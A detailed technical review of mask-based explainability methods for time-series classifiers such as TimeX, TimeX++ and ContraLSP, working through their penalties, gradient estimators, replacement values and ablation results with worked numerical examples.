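Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another, and X′ contains the kept cells. The first term makes the explanation informative, and the second is supposed to make it compact.

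The paper points out that the second term can fail at this. In its example, the early cells of a series are coin flips worth 0 or 1, and one later cell holds their sum plus some Gaussian noise. The label depends only on whether that later cell exceeds a threshold, so the compact explanation is that cell alone. But its value is continuous, and knowing it exactly counts as infinite information about the series. The long run of coin flips therefore scores better under the objective, because its information is finite.

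To avoid this, the paper replaces I(X; X′) with two penalties on the mask:

α × (sum of the entropies of all cells) + γ × (number of kept cells)

The paper says that the entropy penalty makes the mask almost deterministic, with every π close to 0 or 1. It also says that the whole expression can be rewritten as the KL penalty from TimeX, and refers to an appendix for the proof.

**The signs do not agree.** The new objective adds entropy as a cost, whereas the KL penalty subtracts it. The appendix first fixes the average share of kept cells at a chosen value p, which turns the size penalty into a constant, and then defines r by setting γp/α equal to −log r − log(1 − r). From there it equates the two expressions in a single step. We can check this step for one cell at r = 0.5, using logarithms to base 2 and dividing by α. The constant is then 2, and the two sides are:

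| Cell | Entropy plus constant | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| decided (π = 1) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 |
| undecided (π = 0.5) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 |

Minimising the left-hand side favours the decided cell, but minimising the right-hand side favours the undecided one, and no choice of constant can fix this. A smaller error is that the appendix omits the weights π and 1 − π from the two logarithms in the KL penalty, which expands to −π log r − (1 − π) log(1 − r).

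The training algorithm uses the KL version, so the published results were obtained with a penalty that favours undecided cells. This mismatch does not invalidate the results, but it means the paper's explanation for why the masks should be nearly deterministic does not apply to them. If the masks are nearly deterministic, something else must be the cause, most likely the prediction loss. None of the ablations, which remove parts of the method one at a time, compares the KL penalty with the entropy penalty that the paper argues for.

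Zheng and colleagues repeat the claim in the 2026 extension, where they describe the KL term as penalising both the size and the entropy of the mask. They also call it an upper bound on I(X; X′). This bound cannot hold for real-valued series, because the coin-flip example shows that I(X; X′) can be infinite while the KL term stays finite. When averaged over series, the KL term does bound the information that the positions of the kept cells carry about the series. Limiting that information is reasonable, but the bound leaves out the values in those cells.

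Ma and colleagues describe the reference coin as a sparse prior that prevents the trivial mask that keeps everything. This is accurate at r = 0.1, but at r = 0.5 the penalty equally discourages keeping everything and dropping everything.

### Tests of r

Queen and colleagues varied r from 0.1 to 0.9 on SeqComb-UV and kept all other settings fixed. AUPRC and AUP were lower at small values of r and stable above 0.4, so they recommend a value near 0.5. They say users can lower r if they expect the important pattern to be sparse.

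Their own test gives little support for that advice. Most series in SeqComb-UV have two informative stretches of 10 to 20 steps each, out of 200, so 10% to 20% of the cells are salient. If r were a target for the share of kept cells, values between 0.1 and 0.2 should have done best, but they did worse than 0.5. The joint effect in the table above may partly explain this. The classes in this dataset depend on which pair of trends appears, so one trend helps the prediction less when the mask usually drops the other.

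The sweep in *TimeX++* covered FreqShapes (a synthetic dataset of regularly spaced spikes), SeqComb-MV (the four-channel version of SeqComb-UV) and ECG recordings. Low values of r mainly reduced AUR, and performance was stable between 0.4 and 0.7. Both papers report using r = 0.5 throughout their experiments, but their lists of settings give r = 0.1 and no smoothness penalty for PAM, a dataset of human activities recorded with 17 sensor channels. PAM has no known salient cells, so AUPRC could not be used to check this choice.

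Zheng and colleagues use r = 0.1 by default for a second task, generating counterfactuals. A counterfactual is an altered version of the series that the classifier puts in a different class, and here the mask determines which cells the method may alter. As r increases, the classifier puts more of the altered series in the intended class, and does so with more confidence, but the alterations are larger and cover more cells.

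Their results also show that r controls the size of the mask only loosely. Averaged over all cells, the mask value was 0.084 on ECG, 0.139 on a dataset of epileptic seizures, 0.214 on FreqShapes and 0.516 on SeqComb-UV. If all four used the default r, the same setting produced masks that differed in size by a factor of six. In Dynamask, by contrast, the user sets the share of cells to keep and the penalty enforces it. A user who needs a generator's explanation to cover exactly 5% of the cells has to take the top-ranked 5%.

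### The smoothness penalty

The second penalty adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring time steps, separately for each channel:

L_con = (1/(T × D)) × Σ over d, Σ over t of |π(t,d) − π(t+1,d)|

Dynamask penalises jumps in the same way but applies the penalty to the mask itself, whereas here it applies to the keep probabilities, before the mask is sampled. A ten-step stretch where every probability is 0.5 has no jumps and so incurs no penalty, but a mask sampled from it switches between keeping and dropping 4.5 times on average.

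In the pulse example, a table with 0.9 for A3 and A4 and 0.1 elsewhere has one rise and one fall of 0.8, for a total change of 1.6. Spreading the rise over two steps, from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, gives the same total as a sudden jump. A wide block also receives the same penalty as a narrow one, so the penalty alone does not favour trimming the edges of a pattern. Queen and colleagues credit the penalty for the high AUR of TimeX, whose masks tend to cover larger portions of a pattern, whereas integrated gradients picks out isolated points.

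In the formulas, the KL penalty is a sum over cells, while the smoothness penalty is an average. For the pulse table at r = 0.5, the KL penalty is 4.42 and the smoothness penalty is 0.13. The difference matters when reimplementing the penalties because, with fixed weights, the KL penalty becomes relatively stronger as the series gets longer, unless the code averages it too.

Whether the smoothness penalty helps depends on the shape of the evidence. In *TimeX++*, removing the penalty lowered AUPRC on ECG from 0.66 to 0.61. The known salient cells in that benchmark form one unbroken stretch, the QRS complex, which is the sharp central spike of the heartbeat. For counterfactuals, Zheng and colleagues found that the penalty helped on FreqShapes but hurt on ECG, which they explain by the critical ECG patterns being spread over several separate segments. On the same recordings, then, the penalty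 helps when the benchmark marks one interval as correct and hurts when the test is whether changing the selected cells changes the class. The first result is therefore not good evidence that the classifier uses only one interval.

### Selecting channels

Users often want to know which sensors mattered before they ask when. The generator has no separate output for sensor importance, and neither penalty treats a sensor's channel as a unit. The KL penalty is summed over cells regardless of their position. The smoothness penalty links each cell only to its neighbours in time within the same channel.

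Suppose the mask has to cover two separate events. The table has two rises and two falls whether both events are in channel A or one is in A and the other in B, so using a second channel doesn't increase the penalties. If a generator concentrates its mask in a few channels, it learned to do so from the data and the prediction loss.

Having no penalty on the number of channels is an advantage in SeqComb-MV, where Queen and colleagues place the informative trends on randomly chosen channels and the explainer has to find both the time and the channel. Such a penalty could make the explainer miss one of the trends. Leaving it out is less convenient for an engineer who wants to know which three of twenty sensors to inspect.

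The penalty even discourages excluding a channel completely. Boiler, a dataset of simulated heating faults, has 20 channels and 36 time steps. At r = 0.5, setting every probability in one channel to zero adds 36 × 0.693 = 25 to the penalty, while leaving them all at 0.5 adds nothing. At r = 0.1, excluding the channel adds only 3.8, but if its probabilities stay at 0.1, a sampled mask still includes at least one of its cells 98% of the time.

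The obvious channel score is the sum of the keep probabilities over time:

S(d) = Σ over t of π(t,d)

This is the expected number of cells that the mask keeps in channel d. In a long series, the many background cells can outweigh a short event. For example, a channel in PAM has 600 steps. With r = 0.5, if ten cells have a probability of 0.98 and the rest sit at 0.5, the channel scores 304.8. A channel with no event scores 300, but if its probabilities drift up to 0.51, it scores 306 and ranks first.

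Using the highest probability in each channel avoids this, since 0.98 is well above 0.51, but it makes a single stray cell count as much as a long pattern. Counting the cells above a threshold is a compromise, but the result depends on the threshold, which must be above r to be meaningful. None of these scores preserves timing or shows how the channels work together. If two channels have equally high scores, the classifier may need both for its prediction or only one.

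## Sampling a mask and making it discrete

The penalties are computed from the keep probabilities, so gradient descent can minimize them directly. The prediction loss is harder to minimize because it is computed on a masked series. To produce that series, the training loop randomly keeps or masks each cell according to its keep probability, and the gradient must pass back through this sampling step to reach the probabilities.

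### Why a coin flip blocks the gradient

A program can flip a biased coin by drawing a number u between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and applying this rule:

M = 1 if u > 1 − π, and 0 otherwise

If π is 0.7, a draw of 0.4 keeps the cell and a draw of 0.2 drops it. Raising π to 0.71 would change neither result. For any given draw, the mask value is a step function of π. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, point out that the derivative of such a choice is zero except at the jump, where it is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes along the path from the loss to the generator's weights, so a single zero slope makes the whole gradient along that path zero.

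The average output over many flips does change smoothly. Take the pulse example with zeros as replacement values, and suppose the mask always keeps A4 and keeps A3 with probability π. The output is 0.982 with A3 and 0.5 without it, so the average output is 0.982π + 0.5(1 − π). The slope, 0.482, gives the generator a measure of how much A3 matters.

With one uncertain cell, we can find the slope by trying both outcomes. Maddison and colleagues say that averaging over all outcomes is always better when it is feasible. It is feasible for the pulse example but not for an intensive-care record, so training has to estimate the slope from a few sampled masks, often just one. An estimator is biased if its average over many draws is wrong, and noisy if it varies a lot from draw to draw.

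### The score-function estimator

The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, multiplies the output by the slope of the log-probability of the sampled mask:

estimate = F(masked series) × ∂ ln P(M) / ∂π

For a single cell, the second factor is 1/π if the mask keeps the cell and −1/(1 − π) if it doesn't. With π at 0.7, keeping A3 gives an estimate of 0.982/0.7 = 1.40, and dropping it gives −0.5/0.3 = −1.67. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average exactly 0.482, which is the slope, so the estimator is unbiased. But it is very noisy, with a standard deviation of 1.41, about three times the slope.

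Subtracting a baseline from the output reduces the noise without adding bias, as long as the baseline does not depend on the draw. If we subtract the average output, 0.837, the two possible estimates become 0.21 and 1.12, and the standard deviation falls to 0.42.

The problem gets worse with more cells. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) note in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* that the variance grows linearly with the number of sampled values. All cells share one output, so each cell's estimate picks up the effects of every other cell's draw. Suppose the other cells make the output vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the cell of interest changes it by only 0.001. At π = 0.7, the noise in that cell's estimate is about 0.22, and averaging it down to the size of the effect would take about 48,000 draws.

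This estimator needs only the classifier's outputs, so someone without access to gradients could still use it to train a generator, though this would take many more classifier runs. The other estimators in this section need the gradient of the model that processes the masked series.

### A soft coin

Maddison and colleagues and Jang, Gu and Poole independently proposed replacing the step with a smooth curve. The first group called the result the Concrete distribution and the second called it Gumbel-Softmax. The general version chooses among any number of options by adding random noise to the log-probability of each. For a choice between keeping and dropping, it reduces to a sigmoid, a simplification that *Concrete Dropout* (2017) uses to learn how often a network should switch off its own units during training:

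soft value = sigmoid( [ln(π/(1 − π)) + ln(u/(1 − u))] / temperature )

The first logarithm is the log-odds of keeping the cell, which the generator computes just before its final sigmoid. The second is the noise. The temperature is a positive setting that controls how gradual the curve is.

With π = 0.7, the log-odds are 0.847. A draw of u = 0.4 adds −0.405, for a total of 0.442. Dividing by a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.884, and the sigmoid turns this into a soft value of 0.71. A draw of u = 0.2 adds −1.386, for a total of −0.539, and the same steps give a soft value of 0.25. Rounding the soft values at 0.5 gives hard values of 1 and 0, the same results as the original coin.

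This agreement is exact at every temperature. The soft value exceeds one half only when the expression in square brackets is positive, which happens when u is greater than 1 − π and so has probability π. Dividing by the temperature cannot change the expression's sign, so the rounded mask keeps the cell with probability exactly 0.7.

The temperature does affect the soft values and their slopes. The table gives slopes with respect to the log-odds, and its bottom row shows the averages for a real coin.

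| Temperature | Soft value, u = 0.4 | Soft value, u = 0.2 | Average soft value | Average slope | Standard deviation of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.638 | 0.155 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.190 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.699 | 0.209 | 0.55 |
| Real coin | 1 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.210 | – |

At high temperatures the slopes vary little but are too small on average. Lowering the temperature brings their average close to the correct value but makes them vary widely, because most draws land on the flat parts of the curve and a few on its steep middle. Jang, Gu and Poole start at a high temperature and gradually lower it, while Queen and colleagues keep it at 1 in all their TimeX experiments.

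### The straight-through estimator

With a soft mask, the model processes a series in which most cells are a blend of data and replacement. The straight-through estimator avoids this by using the hard mask in the forward pass and a smooth substitute only to compute the gradient. The simplest version, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville proposed in 2013, sets the slope of M with respect to π to 1, as if M were equal to π. The version by Jang, Gu and Poole rounds the soft value in the forward pass and uses the slope of the soft value in the backward pass.

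TimeX samples a mask with Gumbel-Softmax and then applies a straight-through step. Ma and colleagues sample a hard mask for TimePNS and pass the gradient through the probabilities. Zheng and colleagues describe the same approach for their extension of TimeX++.

In the pulse example, the bias arises because the estimator measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in A3's mask value, although that value can only jump between 0 and 1. The slope is only 0.07 when the mask keeps A3, because the sigmoid is saturated, and 1 when the mask drops it. With π = 0.7, the average is 0.7 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.35, but the true slope is 0.482. The gradient understates the importance of A3 most when the mask keeps it.

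Here are all the estimates of that slope, for one cell with π = 0.7:

| Estimator | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.482 | 0 |
| Score function | 0.482 | 1.41 |
| Score function with average output as baseline | 0.482 | 0.42 |
| Soft mask, temperature 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Straight-through, slope 1 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Straight-through with soft slope, temperature 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
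| Straight-through with soft slope, temperature 1 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The score function with a baseline would be the best choice on this evidence alone, but the comparison covers only one uncertain cell. With many cells, the estimators that use the classifier's gradient have a large advantage because a single backward pass gives each cell its own slope.

*Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a paper on gradient estimators, describes the usual trade-off for the straight-through version, in which a lower temperature reduces bias but increases variance. However, some bias can remain as the temperature approaches zero. The average for the soft mask then approaches the correct 0.482, but the average for the straight-through version with the soft slope approaches 0.54, the midpoint of the two end slopes (0.07 and 1). Queen and colleagues acknowledge that straight-through estimators work in practice but have little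 theory behind them.

Jang, Gu and Poole compared these estimators on images of handwritten digits, using networks with 200 binary units. The first task was to predict the lower half of a digit from the upper half, and the second was to generate digits. Lower scores are better. The soft version scored 58.5 on the first task and 105.0 on the second, compared with 59.3 and 111.5 for its straight-through counterpart and 72.0 and 112.2 for the score function. Training with soft values gave the best scores even though all networks used hard values in the final test. If hard masks help in explaining time series, better gradients are therefore unlikely to be the reason. More plausibly, hard masks help because they change the series the model receives.

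### Clipped Gaussian gates

ContraLSP takes a different approach. Liu and colleagues argue that approximations to Bernoulli masks have too much variance, so they add normally distributed noise to a number and clip the result:

m(t,d) = min(1, max(0, μ′(t,d) + ε)), with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation δ

Here μ′ is the value that ContraLSP computes for each cell from its fitted table and its trend network, before clipping. The training procedure keeps δ fixed. To limit the size of the mask, it penalises the expected number of cells with a mask value above zero, which has an exact formula:

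expected size = Σ over all cells of ½ + ½ erf( μ′(t,d) / (√2 δ) )

The error function, erf, gives probabilities for the normal distribution. If δ = 0.5 and μ′ = 0.5, for example, the noisy value is positive in 84% of draws, so the cell adds 0.84 to the expected size. The mask value is exactly 0 in 16% of draws, exactly 1 in another 16%, and between 0 and 1 in the remaining 68%. The formula therefore measures how often the mask admits any of the cell, rather than how much it admits on average, which is 0.5.

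The gradient of the prediction loss is unbiased for these clipped masks because the forward and backward passes use the same noisy values, but it is biased as an estimate for a strictly binary mask because many of those values are fractions. The gradient is noisy because the clipping function has a slope of 1 between the limits and 0 beyond them. In the example, 32% of draws give zero gradient from the prediction loss. If μ′ falls to −1.5, only about one draw in 740 gives a positive mask value, so a cell that training excludes too early may never return.

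### Do masks have to be binary?

Queen and colleagues argue that masks over continuous measurements should be discrete. A fractional mask rescales the measurements, so it can preserve the pattern a model detects even when it ranks the cells in the wrong order.

Suppose a classifier picks its class from the position of the largest value, and the series is 1, 2, 10, 4, 3. The third cell decides the class. A mask of 0.5 on the third cell, 0.9 on the fourth and 0 on the rest, with zeros as replacement values, turns the series into 0, 0, 5, 3.6, 0. The largest value is still in the third cell, so the prediction stays the same, but the fourth cell has a higher mask value than the cell that decides the class.

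This shows that a wrongly ranked mask can preserve the prediction, but not that training would produce one. If the loss also penalized the sum of the mask values, a mask with 0.01 on the third cell and 0 elsewhere would have a much smaller penalty than the wrongly ranked mask. It would leave a series of 0, 0, 0.1, 0, 0, which gives the same prediction, and it would rank the cells correctly.

At TimeX's default target rate of 0.5, however, the penalty does not favour small masks. A fractional mask of 0.5 everywhere halves every value, leaves the largest value in the third cell, and incurs no penalty. The resulting saliency map is flat, so it does not show which cells matter. With hard masks, a keep probability of 0.5 removes the third cell half the time, and the generator can prevent this only by raising that cell's probability. This is a stronger reason for binary masks than the ranking example,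 although it depends on the choice of penalty.

Soft sampling weakens this pressure but doesn't remove it. At temperature 1 and π = 0.5, the soft value is u, so each cell is multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. The third cell, with a value of 10, remains larger than the fourth after masking in 80% of draws, compared with 50% under a hard mask.

The argument is weaker for classifiers that respond to amplitude. In the pulse example, multiplying A3 and A4 by 0.5 lowers the output from 0.982 to 0.5, so the prediction loss penalises the rescaling. Hard masks can also distort a pattern. Masking the 3 in the rising series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 can turn it into 1, 2, 0, 4, 5, which no longer rises throughout, whereas multiplying every value by 0.9 preserves the rise. Queen and colleagues call discrete masking "necessary" for learning interpretable masks on continuous series, but their example supports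 only the claim that fractional masks carry a particular risk.

### What happens without the straight-through step

Queen et al. and *TimeX++* both report ablations that keep the mask continuous. The table shows the scores without and then with the straight-through step, measured against the known salient cells.

| Dataset | Method | AUPRC | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | TimeX | 0.401 → 0.472 | 0.557 → 0.566 | 0.156 → 0.446 |
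| ECG | TimeX++ | 0.615 → 0.660 | 0.747 → 0.726 | 0.402 → 0.460 |
| FreqShapes | TimeX | 0.670 → 0.832 | 0.640 → 0.722 | 0.545 → 0.638 |
| FreqShapes | TimeX++ | 0.779 → 0.891 | 0.732 → 0.781 | 0.656 → 0.662 |
| SeqComb-MV | TimeX | 0.569 → 0.688 | 0.872 → 0.833 | 0.323 → 0.387 |
| SeqComb-MV | TimeX++ | 0.727 → 0.759 | 0.873 → 0.878 | 0.348 → 0.391 |

The main text on TimeX reports a 9.44% gain in AUPRC on ECG, but the table values imply a gain of 7.1 percentage points, or 17.6% in relative terms.

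AUPRC improves in all six comparisons, which is good evidence that the step helps these two systems rank cells. AUP falls slightly in two of the six, TimeX++ on ECG and TimeX on SeqComb-MV, so in those cases continuous masks gave higher precision on average across thresholds. TimeX's AUR on ECG nearly triples, but much of that gain could come from salient cells getting higher scores rather than better ranks.

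The ablations are a weaker test of the argument about rescaled values. TimeX applies the mask inside the transformer where it can, multiplying the attention weights that control how much each time step contributes. Queen and colleagues describe the continuous version in their ECG ablation as soft attention masking, which leaves the input values unchanged. They mask the values directly for multivariate inputs, so SeqComb-MV is the closest test of their argument. Making the mask discrete on that dataset raised AUPRC by 0.118 but lowered AUP by 0.040. In TimeX++, another network processes the mask and the series before the classifier, so its ablation does not isolate the effect of rescaling either.

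Neither ablation varies the temperature. At temperature 1 and π = 0.5, 80% of soft values lie between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with about 11% at temperature 0.1. Testing soft masks at several temperatures would show whether training needs exact zeros and ones or only values close to them. The 2026 paper by Zheng and colleagues reprints the TimeX++ results, identical to three decimals, so it adds no independent evidence. The TimePNS ablations cover its second training stage and keep the straight-through step.

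### From training masks to a finished explanation

After training, the generator still produces a table of probabilities. Queen and colleagues show these probabilities to the user, while the algorithm in *TimeX++* samples a final mask, which makes the explanation partly random. If the background cells of a heartbeat have keep probabilities of 0.5, two samples will disagree on about half of them. However, the accuracy measures in *TimeX++* are threshold-based, so they suit the probabilities better than a single binary sample.

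Another option is to keep a fixed share of the highest-ranked cells. *TimeX++* removes the top 10% in one of its tests, and Ma and colleagues use the top 25% in one comparison and the top 50% in a case study. Keeping a fixed share makes explanations from different methods equal in size, but it discards the generator's estimate of how many cells matter.

These explanations can differ a lot from the masks used in training. Suppose an intensive-care record has 1,488 cells, of which 88 important ones have a keep probability of 0.9 and the other 1,400 have 0.1. A training mask keeps about 79 of the important cells and about 140 background cells. A threshold of 0.5 keeps all 88 important cells and no background cells. The top 10% contains the 88 plus 61 background cells, chosen by tiny differences in probability, while the top 5% leaves out 14 of the important ones. If the background probability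 were 0.5, training masks would include about 700 background cells, and the model would never have processed an input close to one with only the 88 important cells during the generator's training.

Thresholding can remove the whole explanation. In the simplified calculation for two interchangeable cells, a target rate of 0.1 gave each cell a keep probability of 0.48. Keeping either cell is enough to preserve the prediction, and a randomly sampled mask keeps at least one of them 73% of the time, but a threshold of 0.5 drops both.

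The finished mask itself is therefore worth checking, by applying it to the series and running the classifier once more. For a map of probabilities, one could sample 100 masks and report how often the prediction stays the same. Either check takes little compute, but its result also depends on the values that replace the dropped cells.

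## Replacement values and the model that judges the masked series

A mask generator learns by comparing the predictions for the original series and the masked series. If they differ, the mask has probably dropped something the classifier uses. But the values that fill the dropped cells can also change the prediction. Zero, for example, is not a neutral heart rate. In standardised data, zero is the average, but a long flat run of averages may still be unlike anything in the training data.

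A masked series is often out of distribution, so the classifier's output for it may mean little. *TimeX++* points out that the training data contain the kept cells only as parts of complete series. Queen and colleagues call this the occlusion problem. They compare the resulting explanations to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that change a model's output without altering anything relevant.

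### Independent noise in a smooth series

When TimeX masks the values themselves, it fills the dropped cells with random noise, and TimeX++ starts from the same kind of noise. Each cell has its own normal distribution, with the mean and variance of that cell over the whole dataset:

b(t,d) ~ N(μ(t,d), σ²(t,d)), drawn independently for every cell

Suppose the dataset consists of sine waves with an amplitude of 1 and a period of 50 steps, each starting at a random point in its cycle. Every cell then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The table shows six steps of one wave and a mask that drops three of them.

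| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Masked series | 0.13 | −0.61 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.59 | −0.20 |

Each replacement is an ordinary value for its cell, but the resulting sequence has unusually large jumps. The original wave never changes by more than 0.13 from one step to the next, while the masked series jumps by 1.55. Over the whole dataset, the typical (root-mean-square) change between neighbours is 0.09, but it is 1.0 for pairs that include a replaced cell. If the mask keeps half the cells at random, three quarters of neighbouring pairs include a replaced cell.

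Suppose the classifier separates slow waves from fast ones by the size of these changes. Two or three neighbouring cells are enough to show that this wave is slow, but the noise in the other cells makes the masked series look fast. The generator can preserve the prediction only by keeping almost every cell, so its explanation would cover nearly the whole series. Filling the dropped cells with zeros would distort the series less, because it creates a jump only where a kept stretch meets a dropped one, but it would leave flat gaps that no real wave has.

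Replacement values have to resemble real data and yet carry no evidence for the predicted class. These requirements conflict, because the most realistic value for a dropped cell is the original one, and putting it back removes no evidence. Liu and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a series from one of two classes. Zeros and averages distort its shape, while a blur or a learned replacement can stay so close to the original that it keeps the evidence.

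### Learned replacement values

ExtrMask learns its replacement values with a network and pulls them towards zero. Its loss has no term for making them resemble series from another class. ContraLSP adds one, based on comparisons between series.

Its replacement network, a single-layer bidirectional GRU, turns each series xᵢ into a full table of replacement values rᵢ. The training algorithm splits the replacement tables in a batch into two clusters. For each rᵢ, it picks the nearest tables from the same cluster and random ones from the other cluster. It then computes the average distance to each group, where the distance between two tables is the sum of the absolute differences between their cells:

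contrastive loss = max(0, D_other − D_same − b) + Σ|rᵢ|

D_other is the average distance to the tables in the other cluster, D_same the average distance to those in the same cluster, and b a margin that Liu and colleagues set to 1. The loss pulls the replacement values towards the other cluster and away from their own, the reverse of a standard triplet loss, so that they resemble those of a different kind of series. The full objective is the sum of the change in the classifier's output, the penalty on mask size and β times this loss.

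The formula does not quite match its stated purpose. Liu and colleagues want D_other to be smaller than D_same by at least the margin b, which would require adding b instead of subtracting it. If D_same is 4.5 and D_other is 5, the printed loss is zero apart from the size term, even though the replacement is still closer to its own cluster. Adding b would make the loss 1.5, again apart from the size term.

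In the pulse example, this kind of replacement network would ideally fill A3 and A4 with zeros when the series contains a pulse, and with a pulse when it doesn't. The second case shows an advantage over fixed values. If the classifier predicts "no pulse" and the replacement values are zeros, an empty mask preserves the prediction but doesn't explain it. If dropping A3 and A4 inserts a pulse, the mask has to keep both, which correctly identifies them as the cells where the absence of a pulse led to the prediction.

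ContraLSP clusters the replacement tables without using class labels, so the other cluster need not correspond to another class. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the resulting counterfactuals may not be strong enough.

Their ablation suggests that the contrastive loss contributes little. On one synthetic dataset, removing it lowered AUP from 0.98 to 0.97 and AUR from 0.80 to 0.79. On another, AUP fell from 0.90 to 0.88 and AUR from 0.81 to 0.80. Removing the trend network, which helps shape the mask, lowered AUP by 0.06 and 0.13, respectively.

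Liu and colleagues also used KL divergence to measure how far the perturbed series were from the real data. On a dataset with few salient time steps, the divergence was 0.073 for averages, 0.052 for zeros, 0.039 for ContraLSP and 0.022 for ExtrMask. ExtrMask was also closest on a second dataset, at 0.010 against 0.039 for ContraLSP. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ExtrMask generating its values from the current series alone, which may leave evidence in them. That is possible, but their plot from a variant of the second dataset shows ExtrMask's values staying close to zero. A method that copied the input would score best on this measure, so a low divergence alone does not show that the replacement values are good.

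### TimeX trains a copy on masked series

Queen and colleagues change the model that judges the masked series. They divide the classifier into an encoder G, which outputs an internal vector (an embedding), and a predictor P, which turns the embedding into class probabilities:

zᵢ = G(xᵢ) and yᵢ = P(zᵢ)

TimeX fine-tunes a copy of the encoder, G′, on masked series, along with a new predictor, P′. The original encoder receives only complete series. Because the copy learns to process masked series, they are no longer out-of-distribution for the model that evaluates them.

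Two losses tie the copy to the original. Both compare pairs of series within a training batch of N:

embedding loss = (1/N²) × Σ over i, j of [cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) − cos(z′ᵢ, z′ⱼ)]²

prediction loss = Σ over i, j of [JS(yᵢ, yⱼ) − JS(y′ᵢ, y′ⱼ)]²

The symbols with a dash refer to the copy and the masked series. Cosine similarity, cos, is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, is a symmetric measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the embeddings of two heartbeats have a cosine similarity of 0.9 in the original and 0.6 in the copy, the pair adds (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 to the sum in the embedding loss.

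The total loss adds the two penalties on the keep probabilities:

total = embedding loss + λ_LC × prediction loss + λ_E × (KL penalty + λ_con × smoothness penalty)

Queen and colleagues match the similarities between pairs of embeddings so that the copy preserves these relationships without reproducing each embedding exactly. They argue that forcing z′ᵢ to equal zᵢ would stop the copy from learning features of the explanations that the original embeddings do not represent. Cosine similarities stay the same if the whole space rotates, so the copy can arrange its embeddings differently as long as the angles between them match those in the original.

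Matching pairs is riskier for predictions. A two-class classifier might give the first class a probability of 0.9 for one series and 0.2 for another. A copy that outputs 0.1 and 0.8 has the same divergence between its two predictions, so the loss is zero even though both predictions are reversed. Queen and colleagues define consistency as agreement on every series, but this formula does not require it. A reversed copy might still produce useful masks, since it would need much the same evidence to tell the classes apart. Comparing the two models' predictions series by series would reveal the reversal.

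The ablation on ECG recordings shows that the two losses work much better together:

| Losses that tie the copy to the classifier | AUPRC | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.472 | 0.566 | 0.446 |
| Prediction loss only | 0.370 | 0.330 | 0.508 |
| Embedding loss only | 0.162 | 0.135 | 0.550 |
| SimCLR loss instead of the embedding loss | 0.477 | 0.490 | 0.478 |

With either loss alone, AUR rises and AUP falls sharply, which means many irrelevant cells get high scores. The prediction loss matters more, but adding the embedding loss to it still raises AUPRC by 0.102.

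The last row weakens the case for the pairwise loss. SimCLR, a contrastive loss that aligns the copy's embeddings with the original ones, gave a slightly higher AUPRC than the pairwise loss but a lower AUP. The ablation is therefore good evidence for using the classifier's embeddings, but mixed evidence for matching the similarities between them.

The copy's embeddings also let TimeX summarise many explanations. It learns landmarks, points in the embedding space that each represent a group of similar explanations. During training, TimeX matches each explanation to a nearby landmark and moves the landmarks to preserve the relationships in the original embedding space. It blocks the gradient from reaching the explanations, so learning the landmarks cannot make the explanations worse. On ECG data, the three explanations nearest to one landmark resembled each other and differed clearly from the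 three nearest to another. A cardiologist could use these groups to see which kinds of pattern the classifier relies on without examining every heartbeat.

The main weakness of TimeX is that its masks explain a model that has adapted to them. In the version of the pulse example where channel B is an exact copy of channel A and the classifier uses only A, the fine-tuned copy of the classifier could learn to find the pulse in whichever channel the mask keeps. A mask with only B3 and B4 would preserve this model's embeddings and predictions as well as the correct mask does. Testing that mask on the original classifier, with zeros as replacement values, would expose the mistake because the output would drop from 0.982 to 0.018.

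Starting from the original weights makes such a change less likely, but the loss does not prevent it. *TimeX++* similarly objects that consistent behaviour in the copy may not mean a consistent explanation, and adds that the copy could learn to recognise the class from the mask itself (signalling).

### TimeX++ repairs the masked series

TimeX++ goes back to the original classifier and changes the series instead. It first fills the dropped cells with independent noise, which gives a reference series r. A second network, the conditioner Ψ, then produces the series that the classifier judges:

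x̃ = Ψ(M, x)

The conditioner is a small network with 32 hidden units. Training adjusts it together with the generator to minimise

total = L_LC + α × L_M + β × (L_KL + L_dr)

with α = 2 and β = 1 in all the listed experiments. The four terms are:

| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| L_LC | average of JS(F(x), F(x̃)) | preserve the prediction |
| L_M | KL penalty + smoothness penalty | regularise the keep probabilities |
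| L_KL | KL(distribution of x ‖ distribution of x̃) | make x̃ realistic |
| L_dr | (1/(T × D)) × Σ (x̃(t,d) − r(t,d))² | keep x̃ close to the reference series |

Here F stands for the probabilities of all classes. Unlike TimeX, TimeX++ directly compares the two predictions for the same series, so a reversed prediction would produce a large loss.

The last two terms partly conflict. The reference series contains noise, which the conditioner never receives and cannot predict, so the average squared distance for a dropped cell is lowest when the conditioner outputs that cell's mean. For the sine waves, L_dr alone would produce a flat line at zero in every gap, and the wave shape would have to come from L_KL.

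How well L_KL does this depends on how the code estimates the two distributions. With an estimate based only on each cell's mean and variance, the jagged series from the sine example would count as perfectly realistic. The direction of the divergence also matters, because the reverse divergence, from the generated series to the real ones, penalizes unrealistic series more heavily than the one in the table. Suppose all real series are smooth, and the conditioner produces smooth series distributed like the real ones half the time and jagged series the other half. The divergence in the table is ln 2 = 0.69, while the reverse is infinite.

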